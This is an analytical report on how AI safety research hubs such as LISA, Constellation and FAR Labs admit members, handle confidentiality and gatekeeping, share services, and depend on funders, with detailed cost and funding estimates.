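Suppose a resident organisation with five staff tests a company's new AI model and finds that it misleads users. The company, which pays for fellows in the same building, complains to the host, and the host asks the organisation to delay publication.

The organisation can refuse, and the worst the host can do is take away the desks. LISA could do so quickly, since it reserves the right to withdraw any membership "in its complete discretion". The published clause mentions neither reasons nor a notice period. It covers whole organisations, single members, individual employees of a member organisation, and people partway through a training programme. LISA could therefore let the organisation stay and bar only the researcher who wrote the report. That researcher would keep the job but have to work from home, away from the other four.

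The organisation could appeal to the trustees, who can overrule the chief executive, or tell its own funders, who may also fund the host. A charity regulator would probably be little help, because regulators don't ordinarily settle disputes over desk space. They deal mostly with filings and the misuse of funds. In February 2025, for example, Cause IQ listed Constellation's California charity registration as delinquent, a status that usually follows a late form or fee.

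A resident's best protection is that it can leave with its staff, grants and data. Some residents can do this much more easily than others. An organisation with its own reserves can rent an office within a few weeks, and the host will take its threat to leave seriously if its fees or reputation matter to the host. A researcher on a one-year grant who came to be around other people has little leverage.

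Lightcone consulted residents before announcing the closure of the Lightcone Offices to everyone, but did not give them a vote. Ben Pace, a member of Lightcone's team, interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based there and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. He asked how closing would affect them and how Lightcone could make the change easier, and he learned of good effects the office had had. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, still made the decision to close, with Pace's agreement.

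Suppose a group leader at an imaginary alignment campus makes the same discovery. The campus is the employer, so its director can order a delay, and refusing could count as misconduct. The group leader can appeal to the director's superiors and ultimately to the trustees. If the campus used Janelia's terms, the group leader's long appointment would protect them much better than LISA's clause protects a hub member. Employment law also forbids some grounds for dismissal.

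The group leader would lose far more by leaving than the resident organisation would. The salary, the two paid scientists, the equipment and probably the unfinished software would all stay with the campus. Campus scientists are safer than hub residents as long as a disagreement stays within the rules, but the resident organisation is better off if the disagreement forces someone to leave.

A hub could give its members more security without giving up control of the building. It could promise written reasons and a month's notice before removing anyone, except in emergencies, and let members appeal to a trustee whose organisation has no desks there. This would be a small burden on the host, although it would slow the removal of someone whose behaviour was upsetting others but hard to prove.

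### Ways into a hub

LISA has had affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation members. Visiting membership is the basic kind, for people who mainly work elsewhere and come in occasionally. They can use the communal areas, book a desk and join LISA's online chat. An organisation applies as a whole, and its staff can then reserve fixed or shared desks with the privileges of residents. It can also ask for a private office if one is free, and run events or seasonal training programmes in the building. When it runs a programme, it chooses most of the newcomers, but LISA can check its choices by removing a participant.

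By the time LISA advertised for a chief executive, the individual researchers in its office had ties to more than 50 organisations and universities besides the resident organisations. No single employer could have hired from so many places at once. This variety also means LISA's staff have to judge work in many specialities, usually without a specialist in each.

Constellation has separate routes for different career stages. It offers ongoing access to established residents, and short visits to people in AI safety and to experienced professionals from other industries who might want to contribute. For the Founders Residency, it asks for references and invites strong applicants to one or two conversations with the programme's lead. Some teams stay connected as affiliates after they leave. The building now has seven floors and houses more than 25 organisations.

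The Visiting Fellowship has the clearest published rules. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, applicants can come from a university, a nonprofit, a government or an AI company. A new group starts each quarter. Fellows continue their own work, set their own hours and have no compulsory activities, but Constellation expects them in the office at least three days a week on average. It pays for their travel, housing and meals. It doesn't pay a stipend, but it may help people who couldn't otherwise afford to come.

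Nobody can be a Visiting Fellow for more than six months in any two years. This keeps places open for newcomers, but anyone who wants to stay longer must get in by another route, usually by joining a resident organisation. In a 2025 call for applicants, Constellation said the fellowship was for people who hadn't spent much time in its office and was meant to make visiting easier for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

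FAR.AI takes applications for FAR Labs from individuals and organisations. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, after which they pay for membership. The free period lets both sides find out whether the arrangement works before committing to it, and it probably shows how someone behaves in a shared office better than a reference would.

| Route | Who it is for | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
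| Visiting member, LISA | People who mainly work elsewhere | Occasional days |
| Organisation member, LISA | Whole organisations and their programmes | Ongoing |
| Visiting Fellowship, Constellation | People working full time on AI safety | Three to six months, with a limit of six in any two years |
| Founders Residency, Constellation | Up to four people from a new organisation | Six months |
| Ongoing access, Constellation | Established people and organisations in its network | No published limit |
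| Visitor, FAR Labs | Individuals and organisations | Up to four weeks |
| Member, FAR Labs | Individuals and organisations | Longer stays |

Salaried staff do most of this choosing. Constellation's job notice *Program Manager, Hosting* describes a person who will "grow and curate the network" by recruiting people as well as answering requests. The manager designs the selection process, judges applicants' technical depth and helps decide which people and groups Constellation should support. The pay was $100,000 to $190,000 a year. According to the notice, over 100 Visiting Fellows came for three months or more in 2024. That equals at least 25 desks in constant use, so the manager has a large influence on who meets whom in Berkeley.

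Alternatively, residents could choose whom to admit. They would know more about the applicants' fields, but they might keep out their rivals, and reading applications would take time from their research. A sensible compromise is for staff to decide after asking two or three residents who have no stake in the outcome.

Outsiders usually enter a campus through someone who works there. A visiting scientist needs a group or project to work with, and must share an interest with it before the visit starts. A visitor who thinks all the campus's groups are asking the wrong question will struggle to find a host. At a hub, that person only has to persuade the programme staff that a different question is worth asking.

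### Confidentiality between neighbours

Janelia's scientists have one employer, which can set a single policy on what they may disclose. People at a hub must keep secrets for many employers, some of which compete with each other. An organisation that tests AI models may see a company's model before its release while sharing the office with a fellow paid by a rival company. A policy researcher may be advising a government that would prefer to keep the arrangement private.

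Constellation wrote in its *Head of Communications* job notice, since closed, that the groups it brings together have "conflicting political and compliance sensitivities" and will only take part if it is independent enough of any faction. Its staff now also run a programme that brings in senior decision-makers to learn about the risks of AI. A researcher could embarrass a visiting official by posting online about who was at lunch.

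FAR.AI's page on FAR Labs and Constellation's page on the Visiting Fellowship describe the desks, meals and events but give no confidentiality terms. The hubs may well put these terms in the agreements that members sign, so a prospective resident should ask to see those agreements before moving in.

The building needs places where people can talk privately. FAR Labs has bookable rooms ranging from single-person call booths to an event space for 50, and LISA's organisation members can request private offices. Shared desks are the hardest to protect, since the person behind you may be different every day. An organisation with access to an unreleased model should have a lockable room and its own computer network, and it should check who else has a key.

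People also need to know what they may repeat. A host can ask each speaker to say at the start of a talk whether the audience may discuss it outside. The online chat needs a similar rule, because a message written for six colleagues may be visible to everyone who has ever visited. Guests should name their employer, on a badge or in person, so that researchers know when they are talking to someone from the company whose model they are discussing.

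The host's staff need confidentiality rules too. A manager at Constellation who helps with both the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships may hear about unpublished work from each company. Constellation could assign a different manager to each programme, or have one manager promise both companies not to pass anything on. Using separate managers is safer but takes more staff.

These restrictions should have limits. If every organisation worked behind a locked door, the hub would provide little more than expensive offices and good food. Most alignment research isn't secret, and its authors want criticism before they publish. It makes sense for a host to restrict access to the few things that could do harm, such as an unreleased model or the details of a security weakness, and to let people discuss everything else.

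### Gatekeeping and pressure to conform

A place at a hub can change someone's career. Alex Mallen credits the Visiting Fellowship with his move to Berkeley and his job at Redwood, and thinks he probably wouldn't have got the job within the following year without it. Constellation publishes his account as praise, but it also suggests what an equally good researcher may lose by being turned away.

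In March 2023 anonymous critics, including two technical AI safety researchers, published a long critique of Redwood, which was still running Constellation. They criticized Redwood's research and its ties to its main funder. They also discussed the office, calling Redwood a gatekeeper for the field and arguing that its working culture affected many people it didn't employ.

The critics had heard from more than ten people, five of them Constellation members, who felt pressure to conform or defer to others there, for example in lunch conversations. Between five and ten people, two or three of them members, told the critics that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, both in and outside the office. Some people in the wider community said they were uncomfortable visiting, and mentioned the lack of women and racial diversity.

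The critics corrected this part of the text on 31 March, the day of their first edits, to make clear that the comments concerned Constellation and not the Lightcone Offices. After checking with the person who contributed most of the material, they separated what happened at Constellation or its events from what its members did elsewhere. They also removed a point about unwanted flirting because the incident happened somewhere else.

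These numbers can't show how common the problems were. The people who spoke to the critics weren't a random sample, the two groups may overlap, and readers can't question anyone involved. The critics admitted that complaints about atmosphere were vague and hard to assess. Still, five members is a lot to hear from in a single office, and people who depend on a place for jobs and introductions have good reason to keep quiet about its problems. The corrections also make the remaining claims a little more credible, since the critics checked with a source and withdrew what didn't fit.

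Redwood saw a draft before publication. In a private comment that the critics reported, it disputed their claim that its leaders didn't prioritize work culture or diversity. The critics accepted that AI safety was mostly male before Constellation existed and that other offices in the area had similar problems, but they thought Redwood was making the imbalance worse. They recommended that it create formal and informal ways for people to complain.

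Other people have enjoyed the same lunches. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, told Constellation that every lunch leads to rich discussion about the future of AI. Constellation chose that quotation for its website, so it is no more representative than the complaints. Both accounts could easily be true, because a confident director of a well-known organisation will find it easier to disagree with a famous researcher at lunch than a newcomer who hopes that researcher will hire them.

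Habryka's regret about the Lightcone Offices carries more weight in one respect, because he was criticising his own decisions. In October 2022, months before the offices closed, he wrote that he had given in to strong social pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", and that this was probably a terrible mistake.

He also worried about what the new offices had done to the community around them. He thought inner circles had become more important as Lightcone and Constellation grew, along with the money and status around them. Although he knew almost everyone, he had begun to fear being left out himself. Several people in AI alignment had told him they thought more clearly after they got away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work was better. He also thought some promising plans, such as slowing down AI development, were hard to discuss seriously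 in that community.

Habryka doubted some of this himself. He suspected that part of his unhappiness was ordinary discomfort at his social world becoming more professional, and that people in this position tend to invent good reasons for preferring the old ways. His account also covers only one office and is mostly a record of his feelings. It doesn't include how many people Lightcone turned away or what became of them.

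The obvious defence of selection is that desks are limited and people join to work near the other members. A hub that admitted anyone interested in AI would soon be an ordinary shared office. LISA's membership page describes a balance between growing a diverse community and keeping an office with a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity".

Pace thought the Lightcone Offices had not been selective enough. Many participants in the MATS programme came for two and a half months, but he would have preferred to meet them first at a four-day workshop and then invest in fewer of them. He also saw few new collaborations in the office except among people who already had a long history together.

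Pace and Habryka could both be right, since they were worried about different mistakes. Working through problems with someone for four days is a fair test of how that person thinks. Whether people feel at ease with them at a party is a poor test, and in a field full of unusual people it will reject some of the best. The danger for a hub is that its test of thinking turns into a test of social ease, or that "mission-aligned" comes to mean agreeing with the people already there. Staff can guard against this by writing down why they reject each applicant. They can check a reason like "has not done any research", and they should question one like "not a good fit".

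Constellation has changed considerably since the critique. Redwood no longer runs it, and Thomas, who led both, is no longer in charge. People outside its circle can apply for the Visiting Fellowship, which particularly encourages applications from women and members of underrepresented minorities, and its time limit prevents any one group of fellows from staying permanently. These changes improve access, but they don't show whether newcomers now feel free to disagree.

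Personal connections still help. The Founders Residency asks for references, which are easier to get for someone who already knows people in the field. FAR.AI accepts open applications for desks, but it currently gives grants only to outside researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it lacks the staff to assess more people. That reason is legitimate, but the policy still excludes capable people without connections, whom the hubs' founders most wanted to help.

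Complaints are the other unfinished matter. Constellation now employs a human resources lead, whose published duties concern its own staff. A resident can take a problem within their own organisation to their manager, but when the problem is with someone from another organisation, only the host has authority over both people. Constellation's pages on its programmes and staff don't explain how to make such a complaint or who would decide it. A short notice would be enough if it named someone outside the residents' social circle who could take complaints to the board.

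## Choosing shared services and working out what they cost

Every hub gives the people it admits a place to work. The other services they get depend on the hub and on how they were admitted. A founder planning a new hub has to decide which services to provide and which to leave to the resident organisations.

The services fall into three layers. The office layer covers the building and its daily running, including desks, meals, meeting rooms, internet, IT help and events. Administration covers the paperwork for employing people and receiving money, such as visas, payroll, fiscal sponsorship and employers of record. Research support is help with the work itself, including research managers, mentors, computing power, engineers and instruments.

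| Layer | Service | Who supplies it at a hub | Who supplies it at a campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Desks, meals, rooms, internet, events | Host | Campus |
| Administration | Payroll and accounts | Each resident organisation | Campus |
| Administration | Visas | Employer, with some help from the host | Campus |
| Administration | Fiscal sponsorship, employer of record | Usually an outside charity or firm | Nobody, since the campus is the employer |
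| Research support | Research managers and mentors | Host's programmes, for fellows only | Group leaders and centre directors |
| Research support | Computing power | Each resident organisation, or the host for some fellows | Campus |
| Research support | Engineers and instruments | Each resident organisation | Campus |

### Desks, lunches and talks

At Constellation, eleven staff support more than 25 organisations, or less than half a staff member per organisation. Four run the site: a lead, a facilities specialist, an IT specialist and a chef. The other seven work in a shared services team that handles data systems, planning and everyday help for researchers. No organisation of five could hire an IT specialist and a chef for just the small fraction of their time it needs, so small groups can have this service only by sharing it.

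FAR.AI has managed with fewer people. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, three people ran FAR Labs in late 2023 while also supporting FAR.AI's researchers and organising its events. FAR.AI says FAR Labs members get adjustable desks with large monitors, fast wired internet, and lunch and dinner every day. LISA and Constellation also serve lunch and dinner, and they keep their offices open around the clock.

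Talks are the easiest thing to share. More than 120 people signed up on LISA's events calendar for a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill. A speaker like him would be unlikely to visit a three-person start-up, and Fox and colleagues wrote that one reason for small organisations to band together is that they struggle to attract speakers.

A host can't do much more than this through the office alone. Pace, of Lightcone, found offices hard to experiment with because a host that has promised people a basic resource must then mostly stay out of their way. He would have preferred an ongoing series of workshops and retreats, with perhaps a small office for independent researchers.

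### The paperwork that residents still do

LISA's founders listed fiscal sponsorship and an employer-of-record service as upcoming in 2024. Neither appears in LISA's later *Membership overview*. LISA may still arrange them privately, but a founder who needs either should get LISA's agreement in writing before turning down another sponsor. LISA was also poorly placed to receive charitable grants on behalf of others before it registered as a charity in 2025.

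Independent researchers with a grant and no organisation are the people most likely to want an employer of record, and they also now have no obvious way to get a permanent desk at LISA. In 2024 LISA had a membership category for individual residents, but the later overview lists only visiting and organisation members. LISA might make an exception for someone who asked.

LISA's third plan at that time was to pay its own research fellows. The later overview doesn't mention these fellowships either, but it covers only membership. LISA now takes fellows from another hub's programme, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, which offers it as a second base for fellows in Britain.

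Constellation makes clear that teams in the Founders Residency arrange their own back-office support and fiscal sponsorship. It does advise Astra fellows who start organisations on business operations, hiring and fundraising, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. This advice can help founders avoid choosing the wrong payroll company, but they still have to run payroll themselves.

A host can help someone get a visa for six months much more easily than for six years, because a long-term work visa usually depends on a particular employer. Astra supports J-1 exchange-visitor visas, and students at American universities can take part on their F-1 visas if the university approves. For the Founders Residency, Constellation can probably sponsor a small number of people, but it warns that they may have to start late.

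Redwood's 2024 tax filing gives an idea of which services a resident organisation still pays for itself. Redwood had six employees that year and worked in Constellation's building, but it still spent about $36,000 on accounting, $3,000 on lawyers and $2,000 on insurance, according to Siviq. If all 25 organisations at Constellation spent as much on accounting, together they would pay about $900,000 a year.

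A shared finance team could probably do the work for less. The saving would be limited because each organisation is a separate legal body and needs its own accounts, tax return and board. Some would also dislike letting the host's staff see their salaries and bank balances, particularly if the host competes with them for grants. This would be a problem for FAR.AI at FAR Labs, and less of one for a host that does no research.

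### Computing power, mentors and instruments

Constellation gives Astra fellows a stipend and access to compute as well as a desk. In 2026 the stipend is $8,400 a month. Fellows who do machine learning experiments can also spend up to $15,000 a month on compute, the processing time needed to train and run AI models. If a specialised AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $15,000 pays for about eight of them running day and night. Over five months, the stipend comes to $42,000, and the host may spend more than that on a fellow's compute, up to $75,000.

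Each fellow meets weekly with a mentor, who helps choose the project, and with a research manager on Constellation's staff. The mentors usually come from outside organisations such as Redwood or Truthful AI, so Constellation can run a research programme without having a senior scientist in every speciality, though it depends on busy people elsewhere continuing to volunteer. Constellation also has a team that helps fellows find jobs afterwards.

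A visiting fellow in the same office gets much less of this. Constellation gives visitors no stipend, so they normally stay on their employers' payrolls. Their employers presumably also pay for any large experiments they run.

FAR.AI built its own computing cluster, "flamingo", a set of linked machines that can work together on one job, and opened it to its staff and partner organisations. FAR.AI's job notice *Infrastructure Engineer* describes work ranging from quick prototypes to training large open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, across several machines. A central group, the Foundations team, runs the cluster and advises FAR.AI's other researchers on unusual jobs.

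Renting a desk at FAR Labs is different from being a FAR.AI partner. FAR.AI's published list of what FAR Labs provides includes monitors, snacks and call booths but not cluster time. An organisation that wants to move in partly for the cluster should ask whether it would count as a partner, how much time it would get and who has priority when the cluster is full.

Janelia's shared facilities give its biologists this kind of help on a much larger scale. The campus employs specialists who run microscopes, breed flies and mice, and design instruments that no company sells. Because they do much of the labour, a group leader can attempt ambitious experiments with only two paid scientists. No grant would let a newcomer buy all of this, since the microscopes that mapped the fly's nervous system took nearly ten years to perfect. But these specialists are useful only while enough laboratories need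 them. A team that breeds flies can do little for someone who wants to study plants, so a campus has good reason to choose a subject and stay with it for years.

The main shared instrument at Flatiron is the computer. The Scientific Computing Core runs the institute's machines for all its research centres and helps scientists use them. The Foundations team does a similar job for FAR.AI. Because the Simons Foundation pays for Flatiron's machines, the people who maintain them and the scientists who use them, it can give an astrophysicist more processors or a programmer's help without anyone negotiating a contract. At a hub, an organisation can use a neighbour's idle machines only after the two agree on price, security and who fixes crashes.

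### What becomes cheaper when people share it

Some costs barely change when another person arrives, while others rise with each person. If a service has a fixed cost *F* plus a cost *v* for each of *n* users, the cost per person is *F*/*n* + *v*. Sharing reduces only the first term. A talk is nearly all fixed cost, so it should be open to the whole building. Lunch is mostly a per-person cost because each extra person eats a meal, although everyone can share the kitchen and the chef.

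The cost of research managers rises with the number of fellows, more like the cost of lunch than of talks. A manager who meets every fellow for an hour a week can support only a limited number, so doubling the number of fellows means hiring another manager. A bigger hub saves little on management, but it may be able to match fellows with managers who know their subject.

Sharing computing power makes it cheaper because teams don't all need it at once. Suppose ten teams each need eight chips 30 per cent of the time and none the rest of the time. If each team keeps its own, they have 80 chips, and on average 56 sit idle. If they share 40 chips, they need half the hardware, and there will be too few chips only when six or more teams need them at once, which happens about 5 per cent of the time.

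This calculation assumes the teams' needs are independent. They won't be in the week before a big conference deadline, when all ten may want their chips at once. Renting extra machines for that week would still cost less than keeping 80 all year. Teams that already rent by the hour don't pay for idle chips, so they save less by sharing, though a group may get a discount for renting in bulk.

Separate organisations can share chips if there are rules about who can use them and someone to maintain them, and a hub could provide both. Organisations with access to a company's unreleased model might have to stay out of the sharing arrangement, because their agreement with the company may forbid running the model on shared machines.

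Engineers are harder to share. A host could employ one engineer for ten resident organisations, but that engineer would have to learn ten codebases, keep each organisation's secrets and decide whose urgent requests to handle first. Sharing makes more sense if the organisations use common methods. Ten teams that rely on the same software for looking inside models could share an engineer to maintain it, without having to show the engineer their results.

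A common employer is most useful when the service is large and some users have to wait for it, as with Janelia's biggest projects. A hub's host can decide who gets a meeting room, but would find it much harder to decide which of two independent organisations gets an engineer for three years.

### The Lightcone Offices' budget

According to Lightcone, the Lightcone Offices cost $70,000 a month in rent, about $35,000 in food and drink, and about $5,000 in contractors. Lightcone guessed that its own core staff's time was worth another $75,000 a year. If the monthly figures held all year, the total was 12 × $110,000 + $75,000, or $1,395,000.

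The cost per person depends on who counts as a user. Lightcone's attendance graph shows how many different people with keycards came in each week of 2022. It is an imperfect measure of regular use because it leaves out guests, who Lightcone thinks raised attendance by 30 to 50 per cent, and counts someone who came once for lunch the same as someone who worked there all week. Lightcone later wrote that 100 or more people had roughly permanent access, so 100 is a reasonable number of regular users. The table divides the whole cost among those 100 and assigns none of it to guests.

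| Item | Cost per year | Cost per regular user |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $840,000 | $8,400 |
| Food and drink | $420,000 | $4,200 |
| Contractors | $60,000 | $600 |
| Lightcone's staff time | $75,000 | $750 |
| Total | $1,395,000 | $13,950 |

A regular user therefore cost about $14,000 a year, or $1,160 a month. This figure depends heavily on the number of users, and would be $17,400 a year with 80 regulars or $9,300 with 150. It would also be about $9,300 if guests added 50 per cent to the number of users and used the building as much as regulars did, but that is unlikely.

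Lightcone estimated that it paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to. It had taken space from WeWork, which rents out furnished offices at short notice, to test whether people would use an office at all. The office was running within three weeks. Lightcone then spent about a year deciding where to go next, and often wanted to be able to leave within two months. At a normal rent of about $47,000 a month, the cost per regular user would have been $11,150.

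That flexibility was expensive even though Lightcone eventually left early. The offices were open for about 20 months, so at a steady $70,000 a month the rent came to $1.4 million. A 24-month lease at $47,000 a month would have cost about $1.13 million, including four months' rent on empty rooms. Lightcone couldn't have known this in August 2021, but a founder who already has committed tenants might do better with a two-year lease than a monthly one.

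The staff figure looks low for anyone starting from scratch. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of each week in an office, and ideally half, to know how well it was working. Constellation advertised a salary of $100,000 to $190,000 for a manager to handle hosting, which is more than Lightcone's entire $75,000 staff estimate. Replacing that estimate with a full-time manager's salary of $150,000 would add $750 for each regular user, before benefits.

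Commercial prices suggest that the estimate is about right. Regus, which rents ordinary shared offices, advertises a desk in Berkeley for $449 a month on a two-year contract, while Lightcone's rent at the normal rate would have been $467 a month for each regular user. Mox, a hub in San Francisco, charges $800 a month for a desk with a monitor, meeting rooms and subsidised meals, while Lightcone's full cost at the normal rent would have been about $930. The comparison is rough because the prices are from different years and Lightcone's meals were free to its users.

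### Other hubs' figures

LISA's proposed budgets fall on either side of Lightcone's. LISA requested funding at three levels on Manifund, a website where charities seek donations. The basic level was $1.22 million a year for staff and minimal office functions, with room for 120 researchers, or about $10,000 a place. The next level added subsidised space for individuals and new organisations and came to $2.28 million, or $19,000 a place.

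These are planned figures, calculated by dividing the money by the building's capacity. If a fifth of the places stayed empty, the cost per researcher would be about $12,700 at the basic level and $23,750 at the next one. An empty desk costs almost as much as a full one, so a new hub's cost per researcher will probably look high in its first year.

LISA's highest funding level, $3.74 million, would also have paid for ten research fellows at about $100,000 each. It was $1.46 million more than the middle level, but the fellowships make up only about $1 million of the difference. The request doesn't account for the other $460,000 or so, which may have been for staff and other costs of running the programme.

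Constellation's latest accounts are harder to use. Lucido Data gives revenue of $12.6 million and assets of $18.3 million for 2024, but lists expenses as zero. That must be missing data, since Constellation paid two of its leaders more than $500,000 between them that year. The expenses can't be worked out from the other figures either. Assets grew by $13.8 million, more than the year's revenue, so Constellation must have taken on new liabilities. These may include a long lease, which accountants record as both an asset and a liability.

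Cause IQ lists Constellation's 2023 spending as $2.81 million. According to an early job notice, over 100 people attended each week, which would make the cost about $28,000 per person, twice Lightcone's. The total includes some of Constellation's own research, but it may cover only part of the year. Constellation paid James Bregan 42 per cent as much in 2023 as in 2024, which suggests that the new organisation took over the payroll well after January.

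Constellation's building was already expensive when Redwood ran it. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which reproduces figures from Redwood's 2022 tax filing, lists $2.07 million for occupancy, mostly rent and similar costs. This is about two and a half times what Lightcone paid, although it also covered space for Redwood's own 38 employees. The filing also lists $1.19 million in office expenses, but adding this to the rent would be a mistake because the category probably includes cloud computing. Redwood still reported $570,000 in office expenses in 2024, when it had six employees and hardly any occupancy costs.

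Redwood also paid about $121,000 in membership dues in 2024. The filing doesn't list the recipient, but if it was Constellation, the dues would explain how Redwood had an office while paying almost no rent. The dues come to about $17,000 a person for the six employees and a contractor who managed research.

A founder planning a fairly plain hub in Berkeley or London could reasonably start from an estimate of $10,000 to $20,000 a year for each regular user. Constellation's higher figure shows how quickly extra floors and staff add to this. User counts can also mislead. One Astra page lists more than 300 weekly visitors to Constellation, and another lists more than 300 weekly visits. If the second is right, as few as 60 people could be coming five days a week, although Constellation's other counts make that unlikely.

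### Adding salaries and computing power

A campus costs many times more per researcher than a hub, mostly because it pays researchers' salaries, while a hub pays only for expenses such as their desks and lunches.

The table shows the full cost of one person doing machine learning experiments. The office cost is Lightcone's. The salary is $130,000, the bottom of Flatiron's range for an associate research scientist, and benefits and payroll taxes are assumed to add a quarter. The computing cost is based on 2024, when Redwood paid two cloud companies and OpenAI $623,000, or about $89,000 for each of the same seven people.

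| Cost per researcher per year | Amount | In the hub's accounts | In the campus's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, meals and site staff | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Salary | $130,000 | None | $130,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $32,500 | None | $32,500 |
| Computing power | $89,000 | None | $89,000 |
| Total | $265,500 | $14,000 | $265,500 |

The same person doing the same work would seem to cost 19 times as much at the campus, because at the hub $251,500 of the cost is in a resident organisation's accounts. A funder that supports both the hub and its residents pays both parts anyway, in separate grants.

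Judging by Redwood's spending, the total seems realistic, if a little low. Excluding the money and improvements it passed to Constellation, Redwood spent $2.24 million in 2024, or about $320,000 for each of the seven. Its two best-paid employees earned far more than $130,000, which explains part of the gap.

Janelia's offer for a new research area gives a similar figure. It was $250 million over 15 years for up to 15 groups, or about $370,000 per person each year if all 15 groups had a leader and two paid scientists. Larger groups would lower the figure, and any shared facilities that Janelia pays for separately would raise it. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a laboratory needs chemicals and animals where an alignment team needs chips.

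Hubs' costs per user are harder to compare when a hub pays its own fellows. An Astra fellow who uses the full compute allowance costs Constellation $117,000 over five months, excluding the programme's office space and managers' pay. Twelve such fellows cost about as much as the Lightcone Offices did in a year. Adding a fellowship like this sharply raises a hub's cost per user, even though its desks and lunches cost the same as before. A funder comparing two hubs should therefore ask each to list its office costs separately from its stipends and compute.

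The full cost also gives a rough idea of how useful a hub has to be. A bare desk from Regus costs about $5,400 a year, so Lightcone's meals, events and company cost a further $8,600. That extra spending is worthwhile if it makes the researcher in the table a little over 3 per cent more productive. A theorist who needs almost no computing power costs much less to support, so the same spending would have to raise their productivity by about 5 per cent.

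## Raising the money and managing conflicts of interest

A basic hub for a hundred people costs one or two million dollars a year. Its users rarely cover the full cost, and philanthropists pay most of the rest, while a campus's owner pays for nearly everything. In both cases, a handful of people decide whether the centre can continue, and some of them may also work there, sit on its board or want to hire its researchers. Those people have a conflict of interest, as does anyone who decides on money, admission or evaluation while having a stake in the result.

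### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving made the grants in the table below while it was still called Open Philanthropy. The early grants paid for office space. Open Philanthropy gave LISA £640,000 for a coworking space, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, lists $280,000 for the office at FAR Labs. The first grant to Constellation was also for an office.

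After its first grants to LISA and Constellation, Open Philanthropy gave both organisations general support, which they could spend as they thought best. The largest sum, two grants to Constellation in June 2024, was for its programmes. Open Philanthropy said these included alignment research and workshops, as well as the related running costs.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
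| Constellation | June 2023 | $3 million | Office |
| Constellation | April 2024 | $3.2 million | General support |
| Constellation | June 2024 | $16.75 million | Programmes and related costs |
| LISA | November 2023 | £640,000 over two years | Office |
| LISA | July 2024 | £563,600 | General support |
| LISA | March 2025 | £1,268,000 | General support |
| FAR Labs | Not stated | $280,000 | Office |

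At the exchange rates of the time, the grants total about $26.4 million, of which Constellation received 87 per cent. Constellation received seven times as much as LISA, far more than their difference in size would explain. This is partly because Constellation also pays for fellows' stipends and computing power.

### What the residents pay

The accounts filed by two hubs allow a rough estimate of how much fees contribute. Constellation earned $1.06 million from services in 2023, or 38 per cent of what it spent, according to Cause IQ. FAR.AI spent $1.14 million running FAR Labs, according to its 2024 tax filing, reproduced by Siviq. FAR.AI earned $429,000 from all its activities, which would cover 38 per cent of that cost.

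Neither hub separates desk fees from other earnings, so the true share from fees may be lower. But FAR.AI's own staff presumably use the office without a payment being recorded as income. The $1.14 million also includes weekly seminars and a programme for new organisations, so members' dues may still cover the daily running costs, as FAR.AI originally planned.

FAR Labs had 40 to 50 members in 2024. With 45 members, a fee that covered all the hub's costs would be about $2,100 a month, compared with the $800 Mox charges for a desk in San Francisco. An established organisation could pay that, but a researcher living on a one-year grant would have to ask a grantmaker for the money, and that grantmaker might well be the hub's main funder.

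### How far each hub depends on one funder

Constellation received 73 per cent of its 2023 revenue from Redwood, which handed over the office's money and other assets that year. Redwood was only an intermediary for most of this revenue. In June, Open Philanthropy granted $3 million for the same office. If the whole grant was part of the transfer, Open Philanthropy supplied at least half of Constellation's revenue for the year.

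The share for 2024 is less certain. Lucido Data gives Constellation's revenue as $12.6 million, while Holdings gives $13.1 million without stating the year. Open Philanthropy awarded Constellation almost $20 million in 2024, more than either figure, so some of the money probably belongs in later years' accounts. If Constellation counted all of the April grant and half of the June grants in 2024, Open Philanthropy supplied 92 per cent of the $12.6 million. If it counted only a third of the June grants, the share was 70 per cent.

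LISA didn't report its income for the year to June 2024, according to the company-data site Endole, but its planned budgets give some idea of the scale. The three grants total $3.2 million. Without fees or other donors, that would cover the basic plan, at $1.22 million a year, from November 2023 until the middle of 2026. The more generous plan, with subsidised desks, would have used up the same money in 17 months.

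LISA had £26,000 in the bank on 30 June 2024, enough for about ten days under the basic plan. It had other assets, some of which may have been easy to sell, and Open Philanthropy awarded it a second grant in July. Still, a host with so little cash has little leverage to negotiate grant terms with its main funder.

FAR.AI appears to have the most varied support, though public records don't show how many donors are behind it. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, compiled from grantmakers' tax filings, lists 14 funders that gave $31.5 million between 2022 and 2025. National Philanthropic Trust gave 46 per cent of this and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation another 34 per cent. Both manage many donor-advised funds, which are accounts where donors put money for charity and then recommend who should receive it. The tax filings list the fund's manager but not the donor, so most of FAR.AI's money could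 have come from one wealthy family or from dozens of people.

One payment of $14.4 million from National Philanthropic Trust makes up almost half the total. Grantable dates it to 2025, but FAR.AI probably recorded it in 2024. The 2024 grants listed by Grantable total only $8.2 million, but FAR.AI reported $23.3 million in contributions that year, and the amount that donors had restricted to particular uses rose by $13.4 million. If the payment was recorded in 2024, it made up 59 per cent of FAR.AI's revenue that year.

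Coefficient Giving's share of FAR.AI's money is hard to work out. Good Ventures gave $1.37 million, or 4 per cent, according to Grantable. None of its three listed payments matches the $280,000 for FAR Labs, so that grant may be part of a larger payment or may have gone through another body. If other grants also went through another body, 4 per cent is too low.

### When one funder pays several sides

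A hub's fees can also come indirectly from its main funder. Suppose a hub gets 60 per cent of its income from one funder's grant and 40 per cent from residents' fees, and the residents get 70 per cent of their own money from the same funder. The funder then supplies 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 per cent, of the hub's income. If the funder loses interest in AI safety, both the grant and the fees will shrink.

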